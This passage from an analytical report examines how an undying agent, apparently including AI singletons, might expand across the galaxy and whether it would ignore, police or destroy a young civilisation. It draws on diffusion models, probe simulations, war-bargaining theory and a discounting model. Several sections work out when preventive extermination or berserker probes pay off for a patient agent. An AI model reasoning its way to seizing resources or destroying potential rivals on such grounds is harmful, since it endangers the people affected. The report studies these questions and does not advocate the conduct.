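Here *N* is the population, *γ* is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and *K* is the largest population the planet can support. While *N* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the population grows exponentially. At half of *K*, the growth rate per head is half of *γ*, and at *K* growth stops.

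Settling new planets raises the limit on population, but only as fast as ships can reach them. Newman and Sagan take an example from the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner. Suppose humanity grows by 2 per cent a year, fills every habitable planet it reaches to Earth's present density, and can travel at the speed of light. After 500 years it will occupy a sphere with a radius of 50 parsecs, or about 160 light years, and its growth must then slow down.

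The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a population that grows at rate *γ* needs a radius that grows at *γ*/3. The edge of a sphere of radius *r* then has to move outwards at speed *γr*/3. Ships of speed *v* can't keep up once *r* is greater than 3*v*/*γ*, which is 150 light years for 2 per cent annual growth at light speed. Newman and Sagan put this as "exponentials defeat power laws". *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* describes a similar limit, the "light cage", with a maximum radius of 300 light years, which matches the formula for 1 per cent annual growth.

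The young civilisation in the thousand-star domain grows by about 0.7 per cent a year. With ships travelling at a tenth of light speed, it could keep doubling at that rate until it had spread about 43 light years, roughly the distance from the centre of the domain to its edge. The agent is therefore right to expect rapid growth on that scale. Beyond it, the number of stars the civilisation can reach grows only with the cube of time, and the same limit applies to the agent. Over long distances, growth therefore depends on how fast each party travels and when it started, not on whether it has descendants.

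### Why immortals might stay at home

Newman and Sagan suggest that an advanced society might abolish ageing and disease, leaving only accidents and astronomical events to kill its members. They give three reasons why such a society might not expand.

The wish to found colonies may itself be a quest for immortality, which people who already live forever would not need. Immortals also need stricter population control than mortals do. In 1954 the biologist Lamont Cole showed that immortals who each have *a* offspring a year multiply exactly as fast as creatures that live for one year and leave *a* + 1. To keep their numbers constant, the short-lived creatures can therefore have one child each, while the immortals can have none.

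The remaining reason is that interstellar travel must be more dangerous than staying at home, and an immortal has more life to lose. If people inherit their attitude to danger, natural selection would gradually remove those without "a deep passion for the longest possible lifespans". Newman and Sagan think the result might be a civilisation committed to stasis and averse to interstellar colonisation.

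Natural selection fits a society without births poorly, since nobody inherits anything. A weaker form of selection still works, because the bold die in accidents and the cautious remain. But a traveller who survives may end up with a whole star system, so we can't tell who will hold the galaxy by counting the survivors at home. Nielsen (2017), in *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, adds that people vary in their tolerance of risk. If only 1 per cent of humanity wanted to explore the universe, that would still be some seventy million people.

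The argument from risk also assumes that travellers risk their own lives. A single agent that sends machines to another star loses only equipment if they fail. Newman and Sagan's reasoning therefore applies best to a society of immortals with bodies to protect, and hardly at all to an agent that grows by adding parts or to a singleton that copies machines.

### Thirty million years or thirteen billion

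Newman and Sagan estimate how quickly a civilisation would spread by treating migration as diffusion, the process by which a drop of ink spreads through water. Ecologists had used the same mathematics to describe how muskrats spread across central Europe after their introduction in 1905. Newman and Sagan also assume that people are more likely to leave a crowded world than an empty one.

In one model, a typical civilisation's population grows by 0.01 per cent a year, and a hundred-millionth of it emigrates annually. This is roughly equivalent to present-day humanity sending 10,000 people to other stars every century. Habitable systems are about three parsecs apart. On these assumptions, the nearest civilisation could have reached Earth only if it had lasted about 3 × 10⁷ years, and it would have settled more than 200,000 planetary systems on the way. With zero population growth, it would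 need 1.3 × 10¹⁰ years to reach Earth, which is close to the age of the universe.

The two figures differ so much because of crowding. If the population grows, each new world fills up and sends out colonists of its own, so the frontier advances at a steady speed. Without births, a fixed number of people spread over more and more worlds, and the urge to leave weakens as crowding declines. In the version of the model that gives the longer figure, the radius of the settled region grows as the eighth root of time, so reaching twice the distance takes 256 times as long.

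Neither figure applies to an agent that expands on purpose. Such an agent doesn't wait until it is crowded, and it can build more machines without adding minds. The zero-growth figure describes a society that neither has children nor builds anything to settle new worlds in their place. Newman and Sagan point out that their slow frontier does not rule out missions to chosen targets, perhaps at more than a tenth of light speed, and suggest that Earth's radio and television signals might provoke one.

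*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) calls the link between colonisation and population pressure "unmotivated and dubious". Colony ships could never carry enough people to relieve crowding at home. Europeans founded colonies in the Americas and Australia for various social and political reasons, once they had ships that could get there. The paper's own model is deliberately pessimistic. Ships travel at one ten-thousandth of light speed, each colony launches one every 10,000 years, and technology never improves. Settlers still fill the galaxy in 10⁸ to 10⁹ years, because the stars drift and carry the colonies into new parts of the galaxy. This happens even if every mature colony has zero population growth.

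Each ship in this model founds an independent colony, so this is not quite expansion without reproduction, but an agent could send outposts on the same schedule. The drifting of the stars would also affect an agent that preferred not to expand. At the speeds in this model, the stars of an eighty-light-year domain would mix with their neighbours within about a million years. The agent would then have to defend scattered stars or keep acquiring new ones to keep its territory contiguous.

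When expansion is deliberate, the frontier can move almost as fast as the ships. In *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012), probes travel at 1% of the speed of light, cover about 100 light years at a time, and pause for 1,000 years to build more probes. Each trip takes 10,000 years before the pause, so the frontier advances at 10/11 of the probes' speed. By contrast, the frontier in Newman and Sagan's model moves more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft.

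Their report also estimates how often two expanding civilisations would meet. The radius of each domain is proportional to the civilisation's lifetime, so its volume is proportional to the cube of that lifetime. The number of civilisations alive at once is also proportional to their lifetime, so the chance of contact rises with the fourth power of the lifetime. If domains typically begin to touch after ten million years, civilisations that last only one million years have about one chance in 10,000 of meeting another. An undying agent that keeps expanding will almost certainly meet any neighbours eventually because it lives so long, and a civilisation with descendants that lasted equally long would meet them too.

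### Probes that copy themselves and probes that don't

An agent with no descendants still has to decide how much its machines may copy themselves. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, worked out when copying is worthwhile. They use "reproduction" for what this report calls replication, since their probes carry out a fixed exploration plan for the civilisation that sent them.

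In the non-replicating strategy, a factory at home builds one probe every ten years, and each probe visits either a single star or a list of stars. In the replicating strategy, the home civilisation spends a century building one probe. The probe lands on a moon of a giant planet, spends 500 years constructing a factory, and then makes a copy of itself every 500 years. All the probes travel at a tenth of light speed, and only one star in ten is worth visiting.

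Single-visit probes send back information sooner than self-copying probes for the first thousand target stars, out to about 100 light years. Beyond that, self-copying probes do better. Probes that visit many stars can compete for longer, because a probe that never stops is in effect immortal, but self-copying probes still do better in programmes that last more than 10,000 years and cover more than a million target stars, out to about 1,000 light years. Varying probe speed between 1% and 50% of light speed makes little difference. Valdes and Freitas also find that if a self-copying probe costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as a single-visit one, it becomes the cheaper choice once there are more than 100 to 1,000 stars to explore.

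Exploration without replication is slow in other simulations too. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) estimates that exploring a quarter of the galaxy would take about 12 billion years with four non-replicating probes and 3 billion with eight. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), which simulates a box of 200,000 stars, replication saves much more time than using the gravity of stars to accelerate the probes.

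All of these models are about exploration, and holding a star presumably takes more than one visit. They still suggest that an agent could acquire a thousand systems without self-replicating machines, but would need them to take a galaxy in a reasonable time. Some agents might refuse to build them anyway. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* warns that imperfect self-replicating probes could, in the worst case, be fatal to humanity, and *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* suggests that a large fleet of non-replicating probes might be safer if it took about as long.

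*Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* (Gros, 2005) describes a civilisation that expands forever but whose colonies don't inherit its commitment to expansion. Because only the original civilisation founds colonies, their number grows linearly instead of exponentially. The same would be true of an agent that allowed no outpost to build another. If it added one system every ten years, it would gain a hundred systems in a thousand years, while the young civilisation grew from one system to about a thousand.

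In this case, not reproducing would make other life more threatening, but only if the agent were so afraid of creating successors that it also gave up replication beyond its home. An agent that trusted its machines to copy themselves would not have this disadvantage.

### When two frontiers meet

Once both sides are expanding as fast as their ships allow, simple geometry shows how much a latecomer can take. The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose agent A starts expanding first, and agent B, a distance *D* away, starts a time *T* later. Both spread at speed *v* through space that isn't itself expanding, and each keeps whatever it reaches first.

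1. By the time B starts, A's frontier has moved a distance *vT*. If *vT* is at least *D*, A has already reached B, and B gets nothing.
2. Otherwise, the two frontiers meet halfway across the remaining gap.
3. Now consider very distant places that lie at an angle *θ* from the line that runs from A through B. B is nearer to them than A is by a distance *D* cos *θ*. It gets there first if this is more than A's head start, so if cos *θ* is greater than *vT*/*D*.
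4. The directions that satisfy this condition form a cone, which takes up a fraction (1 − *vT*/*D*)/2 of the sky.

Let *D* be one billion light years, *v* half the speed of light, and *T* one billion years. A's head start is then 500 million light years. The frontiers meet 750 million light years from A, and B takes 25 per cent of all directions. B would have taken half if it had started at the same time as A, and nothing if it had started two billion years after A.

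So B is a rival for new territory only if A hasn't reached B yet. The young civilisation in the thousand-star domain is already inside A's volume, and every star it could settle there belongs to A or lies within A's reach. However fast it multiplies there, it takes none of A's frontier. It can harm A only by fighting for stars that A holds, or by escaping and getting ahead of the frontier.

A runaway can escape A's domain only if its ships are faster than A's. If it starts from the centre and travels at speed *u*, it catches the frontier after *vT*/(*u* − *v*) years, where *T* is now how long A has been expanding when the runaway sets out. Suppose A has expanded at half light speed for a million years. A runaway at 0.6 of light speed would need another five million years to catch up. If A travelled at close to light speed, the runaway could never gain much on it. An agent with slow ships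 therefore has more reason to fear newcomers inside its domain than an agent with fast ships.

The argument's second premise must therefore include the claim that the newcomers can grow at A's expense. It isn't enough that they will keep growing unless something stops them, because A's possession of the surrounding stars may stop them. The calculation assumes, as Hanson's model of grabby aliens does, that the first arrival can hold what it takes. If A couldn't do that, it would have much more to worry about. But the formula doesn't depend on whether A or B has descendants.

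### Colonists who burn resources to go faster

Descendants could still matter indirectly, by changing how fast a civilisation spreads. If speed decides who gets new territory, colonists who sacrifice everything else for speed should end up at the frontier. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, builds an economic model of this process. Colonists travel in "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow there, and send out more seeds. The average number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

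*G* = *R*/(*CA*),

where *R* is the resources the colony has gathered (after the fixed cost of building a launcher), *C* is the cost of one seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey.

If frontier colonies could regularly achieve a *G* above 1, some could launch their seeds a little earlier, or send them a little further, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until *G* fell to exactly 1, where only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. Colonies grow enormously between voyages and lose nearly all of that growth on the next voyage.

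The same pressure makes tough seeds extremely valuable. If the risk of destruction is constant per light year, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed from a trillion to a million. Halving it again reduces the number to a thousand.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. They could therefore leave large quiet regions behind them, with plenty of unused resources and occasional untouched systems, possibly including the Sun's.

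Competing colonists that take what they can use quickly and move on would endanger anyone living on those resources, but they would have little reason to care about a civilisation that began to grow long after they had left. An agent that intends to keep its territory would care much more, because it would still be there. In this respect, the argument that other life is a threat seems to fit a patient, unified agent better than competing colonists. But a civilisation with descendants could also stay and hold territory.

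Hanson's result depends on the assumptions that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that nobody can enforce ownership of empty oases. These assumptions would not hold within the domain of a non-reproducing agent. Its outposts have the same goals, so none gains by racing the others. It can choose to spread more slowly and waste less unless an outsider is racing it. Hanson says other assumptions would also be reasonable, and he leaves property rights and coordination between colonies for later work.

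### Selection for expansionist values

Hanson's reasoning extends to values in general. Agents whose values favour expansion will tend to take more of space than other agents, so they should come to control most of it. Within a civilisation, this selection requires members who differ, compete for a long time, and pass on their values. A civilisation that fixed its goals early would avoid it. Selection between civilisations doesn't require descendants. If ten immortal agents arise and only two want to expand, those two will end up with nearly all the territory.

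One objection is that agents with very different goals might all expand first and pursue those goals later. The two-frontier calculation gives some idea of how much this matters. If two agents a billion light years apart both expand at half light speed, but one spends a million years thinking before it starts, its share of all directions falls from 50 to 49.975 per cent. Travelling slightly slower also makes little difference. If both start together but one is 1 per cent faster, the slower agent still gets a sphere about 50 billion light years in radius. But if its rival is twice as fast, that radius falls to about 670 million light years.

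Selection between agents of this kind therefore removes those that stay at home and disadvantages those that are much slower, but hardly affects which of the others succeed. We couldn't infer from it whether the winners were cruel or kind, or whether they saw other life as a threat. Selection within a competitive civilisation could be much stronger, because small advantages can accumulate over thousands of generations. For example, colonists who worried about causing suffering would have to take precautions that their rivals could skip, and might gradually lose their place at the frontier. A non-reproducing agent would not go through that process, so it could keep whatever concern for others or hostility it had at the start.

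### Where a childless agent would get its drive

A non-reproducing agent needn't be a product of this selection, so its drive to expand needs another source. The drive may be left over from ancestors who did reproduce, if the agent began as a biological species that later became immortal, or its makers may have built it in. The agent may also have worked out that more resources would help it with some other goal, as the previous section described.

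Each of these sources could disappear. Gros observes that falling birth rates in industrialised countries have already made many people doubt that humans have an innate drive to multiply and expand. Human societies also change considerably within a few thousand years, while settling a large part of the galaxy would take at least a million. He therefore models civilisations that switch between expansion and stagnation. If they spend enough time stagnant, their number levels off, and the galaxy can contain many of them without ever filling up.

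A population spread over many stars is less likely to lose the drive to expand, because expansion continues as long as any branch wants it. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* quotes a version of this point by the astronomer Michael Hart. If the inhabitants of an imaginary planet had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, they might have become interested by 599,000 BC, or the inhabitants of some other planet might have. The paper uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for explaining the absence of visible aliens by a habit that every culture of every species would have to share forever.

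A single agent is a monoculture, so if it decides that it has enough, its expansion ends everywhere. The same paper accepts that a truly unified civilisation could control its growth, but argues that this would require faster-than-light communication. Its example is an interstellar Napoleon, who could never rule colonies further away than light travels in a lifetime. A ruler who never dies would have no such limit, though distant parts would still have to act alone for long periods.

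Hart's point also gives the agent more reason to doubt that newcomers can control their growth, because even if almost all of them wanted to stop, the few who didn't could go on to settle the stars. A united civilisation with descendants could share that doubt.

### Whether fast growth destroys itself

The agent might hope that the newcomers will collapse on their own. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) proposes that exponential growth may be unsustainable for intelligent civilisations in general. Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so no population can increase its use of Earth's resources exponentially forever. Some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have not grown exponentially. Others grew too fast and collapsed. Haqq-Misra and Baum cite Easter Island, where they believe resource depletion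 caused or contributed to a major fall in population.

They conclude that our failure to observe other civilisations is evidence only against those that expand exponentially. Slow-growing civilisations may exist but not have reached Earth yet, and survivors of collapsed civilisations may also exist. Slow-growing civilisations could still travel through space, and one with a stable population might still colonise other systems.

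Selection could also work against expansion. Hanson quotes an argument by the astronomer Michael Papagiannis that only civilisations that overcome their tendency towards material growth will survive the limits of a finite system. The galaxy would then fill with stable and "highly ethical" societies. If Papagiannis is right, an old agent should expect most of its long-lived neighbours to be harmless, and any fast-growing ones to disappear before long.

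*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* raises three objections to this kind of solution. Its supporters haven't explained why reaching a limit would cause a permanent collapse instead of just slowing growth. They also haven't shown how a collapse at home would stop colonies many light years away, which don't share its economy. Finally, they would have to show that the same thing happens to every colony of every species. Early humans spread out of Africa in independent tribes, and the population as a whole could keep growing into new land even if some tribes died out.

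The timing makes it risky for the agent to rely on a collapse. Humanity's energy supply has doubled in about 30 years, according to the same paper. At that rate it would equal all the sunlight that falls on Earth in some 400 years. Using that much energy from sources other than the Sun would warm the planet by about 50 degrees and make it practically uninhabitable. A young civilisation on this course must slow down, leave or collapse within a few centuries. But sending a ship to another star takes far less technology than capturing all of a star's energy, so the civilisation could well launch colonists before the crisis. If even one colony survived, the growth could begin again there. An agent that waited would therefore still have to watch for launches and be able to stop them.

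## Models of conflict: attack, police, trade or ignore

An agent that can stop a young civilisation's launches can probably also destroy it, so it has to decide whether to watch the civilisation or destroy it. An attacker makes a preventive attack because a party that is weak now may become dangerous later, and a pre-emptive attack because it believes its opponent is about to strike. Political scientists have studied both in wars between states, and most models of conflict between civilisations borrow from their work.

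### Why a growing rival can't promise to stay weak

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so it is puzzling that rational parties ever fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post about states that race to build superintelligence, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. The two could split whatever they disagree about roughly 80 to 20 and avoid the losses of a war. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why such deals fail.

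Private information can lead to war, because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has reasons to mislead. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake by announcing how good its army was, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A young civilisation would have the same trouble persuading an old agent that it could hit back. It would also have trouble persuading the agent that it was harmless, because a dangerous civilisation would send the same message.

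The other reason is the commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything. Fearon argues that this problem, rather than growth in power itself, causes preventive wars. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent and the newcomers would fight over all thousand systems in the agent's domain, and that each side's losses from fighting would equal the value of 100 systems.

1. Today the newcomers have a 1 per cent chance of winning. On average, a war is worth 990 − 100 = 890 systems to the agent and less than nothing to the newcomers.
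2. After a thousand years of growth, their chance is 50 per cent. A war would then be worth 500 − 100 = 400 systems to them, so they would accept nothing less, and the agent could keep at most 600.
3. The newcomers would gladly promise today never to ask for more than 100 systems. The agent would keep 900, which is better than fighting.
4. In a thousand years, however, they would gain by breaking the promise, and nobody could make them keep it. The agent's real choice is between 890 systems from now on and all thousand for a thousand years, followed by 600 at most.

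The agent does better to attack unless it discounts the future by more than about 0.13 per cent a year. This is true even if the newcomers are sincere, because they can't bind their stronger future selves. The same problem would arise with a single immortal that had no descendants, though a population of billions makes it worse.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks arise from much the same mechanism. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, summarises Powell's condition: a declining state fights a rising one if power shifts in one period by more than the two would save by keeping the peace. In the example, the newcomers' expected winnings rise by 490 systems, while peace saves 200. If their chance of winning rose only to 21 per cent, the agent would do no worse by leaving them alone. Slowing the newcomers' growth enough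 can therefore remove the reason for war.

Fearon illustrates the pre-emptive case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff they may not manage it. Meeting again and again often makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't help here, because the loser isn't around for the next meeting. Peace is stable only if

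*p*₁ − *p*₂ < *c*₁ + *c*₂,

where *p*₁ is one side's chance of winning if it strikes first, *p*₂ is its chance if it strikes second, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs of war as shares of what is at stake. If going first raises the chance from 20 to 90 per cent, war has to cost the two sides more than 70 per cent of the stakes between them. This describes two parties that can already destroy each other. The agent and a young civilisation are not in that position at first, though they may be later.

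### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) compares civilisations to hunters in a dark wood, each of whom shoots any other hunter he finds. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, explains the argument through two premises. The first, the suspicion chain, is that no civilisation can be certain of another's intentions, especially at distances that make conversation slow. The second is that a civilisation's technology may suddenly leap ahead, so one that is harmless today may be dangerous by the time its next message arrives. Given these premises and finite resources, it seems safest to hide and to destroy anyone who comes into view.

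Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) raise a similar worry in *A Game of Stars*, based on the difficulty of translating an alien language. They describe first contact as a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties attack each other out of mutual distrust although both would prefer peace. According to Dam, they borrow a Cold War game in which war is "risk-dominant", which roughly means that attacking is the safer choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or hold back. They add that it might be premature to conclude that humanity should strike first.

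Naudé, an economist, presents the argument as a thought experiment with two game trees. In one, Earth broadcasts a signal, and the aliens who receive it can reply, stay silent or strike. If they reply or stay silent, neither side gains or loses anything. If they strike, they destroy Earth and gain the value of removing a possible future enemy. In the other tree, the aliens have found Earth and must either strike or give Earth the chance to strike them. Striking is the aliens' best move in both trees.

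The payoffs guarantee that result because, in these games, an attacker loses nothing by striking, a strike never fails or provokes anyone, and peace brings no benefits. Naudé says that a strike might reveal the attacker's position, but leaves this out of the payoffs.

His other argument is that civilisations race for territory, because those that don't settle their neighbourhood may lose it to someone else. Naudé expects any advanced civilisation to be an artificial intelligence that has become a singleton, so his aliens resemble the singleton that copies machines but creates no independent decision-makers. He concludes that humanity should develop AI faster and keep its economy growing, partly so that it can defend itself. Two games with assumed payoffs are weak support for that advice, and Naudé raises doubts of his own. Humans evolved to fear rivals, but artificial minds without that history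 might prefer to cooperate or to avoid one another. They might also learn about distant planets by remote sensing, without needing to go there.

A 2024 model by Kuusela and Roy, which Dam summarises, is closer to the case of the thousand-star domain. In this model, a strong civilisation may attack a growing one if it expects to be overtaken and is unsure what the other wants. The model assumes that all civilisations know each other's locations, and that attacks arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target. Most objections to preventive attack concern assumptions like these.

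### What an attacker can't be sure of

*MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen 2013) compares interstellar attack with Cold War nuclear strategy. An interstellar attacker would be acting on old information. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. A signal from the victim would take 200 years to reach the attacker, and the attacking ships would need at least another 200 to arrive, so the victim would have had at least 400 years to develop. With 100,000 civilisations, the delay would be almost 900 years.

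The attack may also leave survivors who want revenge. If their numbers grew by 1 per cent a year, 5,000 people could repopulate Earth with seven billion in about 1,400 years. Korhonen mistakenly calculates little more than 700, but even 1,400 years is short for an attacker who wanted safety for millions of years. Survivors would also need little to retaliate. A one-tonne object at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half of Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear stockpile.

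Other civilisations might see the attack and decide that the attacker was too dangerous to live near. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilisation might even imitate a primitive one to find out who attacks, as a hunter puts out bait for a bear.

Korhonen combines these risks in a single formula. To escape punishment, the attacker must identify the right targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no third party willing and able to act against it. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, leaving an 18.5 per cent chance of punishment. At 90 per cent each, the chance of punishment is 34 per cent. For comparison, Korhonen notes that analysts have regarded the ability to destroy ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities held about 8 per cent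 of the country's population.

The formula probably overstates the danger, because it treats every failed attack as leading to retaliation. Survivors may be unable to find the attacker, or may prefer to hide. If only half of the failures led to retaliation, the 18.5 per cent would fall to about 9. Old information is also less of a problem in the thousand-star domain, where the agent can keep machines in the newcomers' own system. Korhonen's argument applies best to distant strangers. He accepts that a civilisation with no reason to fear retaliation wouldn't be deterred, but thinks it would have no security reason to attack either. That overlooks a victim that is harmless now but dangerous later, which is the case that matters here.

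Dam examines the problem of witnesses more formally. Ten of the sixteen treatments of first strikes in Dam's survey assume that all the players are known, and Dam asks how far their conclusions hold if the attacker may have missed someone. In one example, an agent that wants to survive as long as possible faces an aggressor that will attack at every step. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks it. Its own strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the aggressor's succeed 99 per cent of the time. With nobody else there, the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three steps if it strikes, and 1.91 if it does nothing.

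Unseen parties might punish a strike or help an agent that holds back. Dam proves that striking then remains the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, only if the agent puts the chance that an unseen party acts at 44.5 per cent or less. The limit is below 50 per cent for every course of action, including restraint. The limit for striking falls as the agent plans further ahead, to 39.8 per cent over six later steps and 3.9 per cent over two hundred.

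Most of this fall comes from the possibility that strangers will help, so it counts less against attacks by undying agents than it seems to. If the agent assumes that no one will help, the limit stays at about 47 per cent even over two hundred steps. The limits also assume the least convenient strangers, and an agent with a definite opinion about who is out there can still work out its best course. Witnesses do not always make attacks less attractive. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks first. A strong enemy then looks for a different target because this one may already be dead, so the agent survives longer than if it had done nothing.

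Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the possible existence of unseen civilisations is a reason not to fear attack. Finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there are many more, and that something prevents them from attacking one another. If both parties reason this way, neither expects an attack, so neither needs to strike first to prevent one. But in the thousand-star domain, the agent itself may have kept the peace, so it can't conclude that peace would last without it. There is also an observer selection effect, because only civilisations that haven't been destroyed can reason this way.

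Witnesses might even become attackers themselves. Dam summarises a game by Navarro and Pereau in which many civilisations would all benefit if one of them destroyed a dangerous world, but the one that does so bears a cost, so each hopes another will act. As the number of civilisations grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost and *v* the benefit. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the chance approaches 90 per cent.

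### Probes that destroy emerging civilisations

Instead of attacking from long range, an agent could put weapons everywhere in advance. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) describes the berserker hypothesis, in which a civilisation sends out probes that systematically destroy potential enemies before they become dangerous. A probe waiting in each system has up-to-date information and can act within days or hours. It can also stay to deal with survivors.

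An attacker must decide when to act. Korhonen calls waiting until the victims have technology a deeply flawed strategy, since by then they may be able to fight or escape. A probe that sterilises every planet where it finds microbes would avoid this problem, but nearly everything it killed might have remained harmless. Whether Earth's survival is evidence against such probes depends on how one accounts for the fact that observers can only find themselves on planets that survived.

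Control is a bigger problem for an agent that doesn't reproduce. Berserkers must copy themselves, carry weapons and make decisions alone for millions of years. If copying errors changed which targets they treat as enemies, they could attack the agent's own outposts. An agent that refuses to make independent successors because it fears value drift has an especially strong reason not to build berserkers.

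A probe strong enough to exterminate a civilisation could usually destroy its launchers and leave its cities alone instead, as in the launch bans that Sandberg and colleagues imagine. The case for berserkers therefore depends on showing that killing takes far fewer resources than policing or is more reliable.

### A model of the choice

The following small model illustrates which quantities determine the choice between these courses. All its numbers are invented. The agent gains 1 unit of value a year for as long as it survives, discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, and has found one rival.

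- If it ignores the rival, it runs a risk *h* of losing everything each year. Its future is then worth 1/(*r* + *h*).
- If it strikes, it removes the rival but faces a one-off probability *p* of ruinous retaliation. Its future is worth (1 − *p*)/*r*.
- If it polices the rival, it pays a share *m* of its yearly gains, and a smaller yearly risk *k* remains. Its future is worth (1 − *m*)/(*r* + *k*).

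Let *h* be 10⁻⁸, which amounts to a 1 per cent chance of destruction over a million years. Let *m* be 1 per cent and *k* be 10⁻¹⁰.

| Discount rate *r* | Risk of retaliation *p* | Ignore | Strike | Police | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2% | 990,099 | 980,000 | 989,901 | Ignore, narrowly |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2% | 9.09 million | 9.80 million | 9.89 million | Police |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2% | 91 million | 980 million | 900 million | Strike |
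| 10⁻⁹ | 15% | 91 million | 850 million | 900 million | Police |

With *p* at 2 per cent, policing is better than ignoring when *r* is below about 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, and striking is better than policing when *r* is below about 9.8 × 10⁻⁹. Patience matters because a yearly risk accumulates, while the agent risks retaliation only once. Even at a 15 per cent risk of retaliation, striking is still the best option once *r* is below about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. In this model, a sufficiently patient agent would accept almost any one-off risk to remove a permanent danger.

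American strategists once reasoned similarly. Korhonen recounts that in 1954 a military study group proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States provoke war with the Soviet Union before Soviet nuclear weapons became a real menace. They thought that if war was possible every year, it would come eventually, and that a later war would be worse. The United States didn't provoke a war, and the one they expected hasn't happened.

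The reasoning assumes that the yearly risk never falls. If it halved every ten million years, as the two parties got used to each other, the total risk from ignoring the rival would never exceed about 13 per cent. Even an endlessly patient agent would then prefer ignoring the rival to taking a 15 per cent risk of retaliation.

The model also assumes that one strike ends the danger for good. Suppose instead that the agent holds its domain permanently, that a new civilisation appears there every hundred million years, and that the agent strikes each one at a 2 per cent risk. The strikes then carry an average yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, twice the risk that remains under policing. If the same patrols can watch the newcomers with no added burden, policing beats striking at every discount rate.

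High policing costs can reverse this. In the last row of the table, raising *m* from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the value of policing to 818 million, and striking becomes the best course. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) lists the costs of peace among four mechanisms that can lead rational parties to fight. The others are unequal information, promises that later become worth breaking, and stakes that the parties can't divide. The last would matter for an agent that wanted to be the only power in the galaxy, since no one can share that position.

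The formulas have no term for descendants. Descendants could matter by making the agent less patient, but a civilisation with descendants can be just as patient as an undying individual. They could also change how much the agent stands to lose. Suppose the agent in the last row is instead a civilisation with a hundred independent branches, and neither the rival nor its retaliation could destroy more than one of them. Striking is then worth 998.5 million, ignoring 990.9 million and policing 989.1 million. Policing is now worse than ignoring because it uses up more than it could save.

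So the civilisation with descendants attacks where the single agent would police, unless the attack uses up more than about eight million years of gains. An agent that could lose everything is more afraid of newcomers, but also more afraid of provoking them. Not reproducing therefore affects the choice only by changing how patient the agent is and how much it could lose, and a larger possible loss doesn't always favour attack. A non-reproducing agent that keeps faithful copies of itself in many places would face the same figures as the civilisation with branches.

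### Civilisations that live in slowed time

A civilisation can also be patient if time passes more slowly for it. Reiss and Feng consider civilisations that move their entire population onto ships travelling so close to light speed that 10,000 years pass outside for each year on board. Everyone ages together, so they could cross the galaxy without outliving the rest of their civilisation.

These ships would be easy to destroy. At that speed, a 100-kilogram object floating in space would hit with about 10²³ joules, comparable to the impact that formed the Chicxulub crater in Mexico. The passengers can't bear strong acceleration, so a ship could swerve by less than 50,000 kilometres over a year of outside time. Anyone who could predict its path would only need to leave some heavy objects in the way.

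Enemies would also seem to appear suddenly. Humanity took about 10,000 years to go from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes, but someone on a ship heading towards Earth would see all of it happen in about a year. Reiss and Feng conclude that such civilisations would have strong reasons to hide, send berserkers, or at least leave automatic defences that can respond before anyone on board notices a threat.

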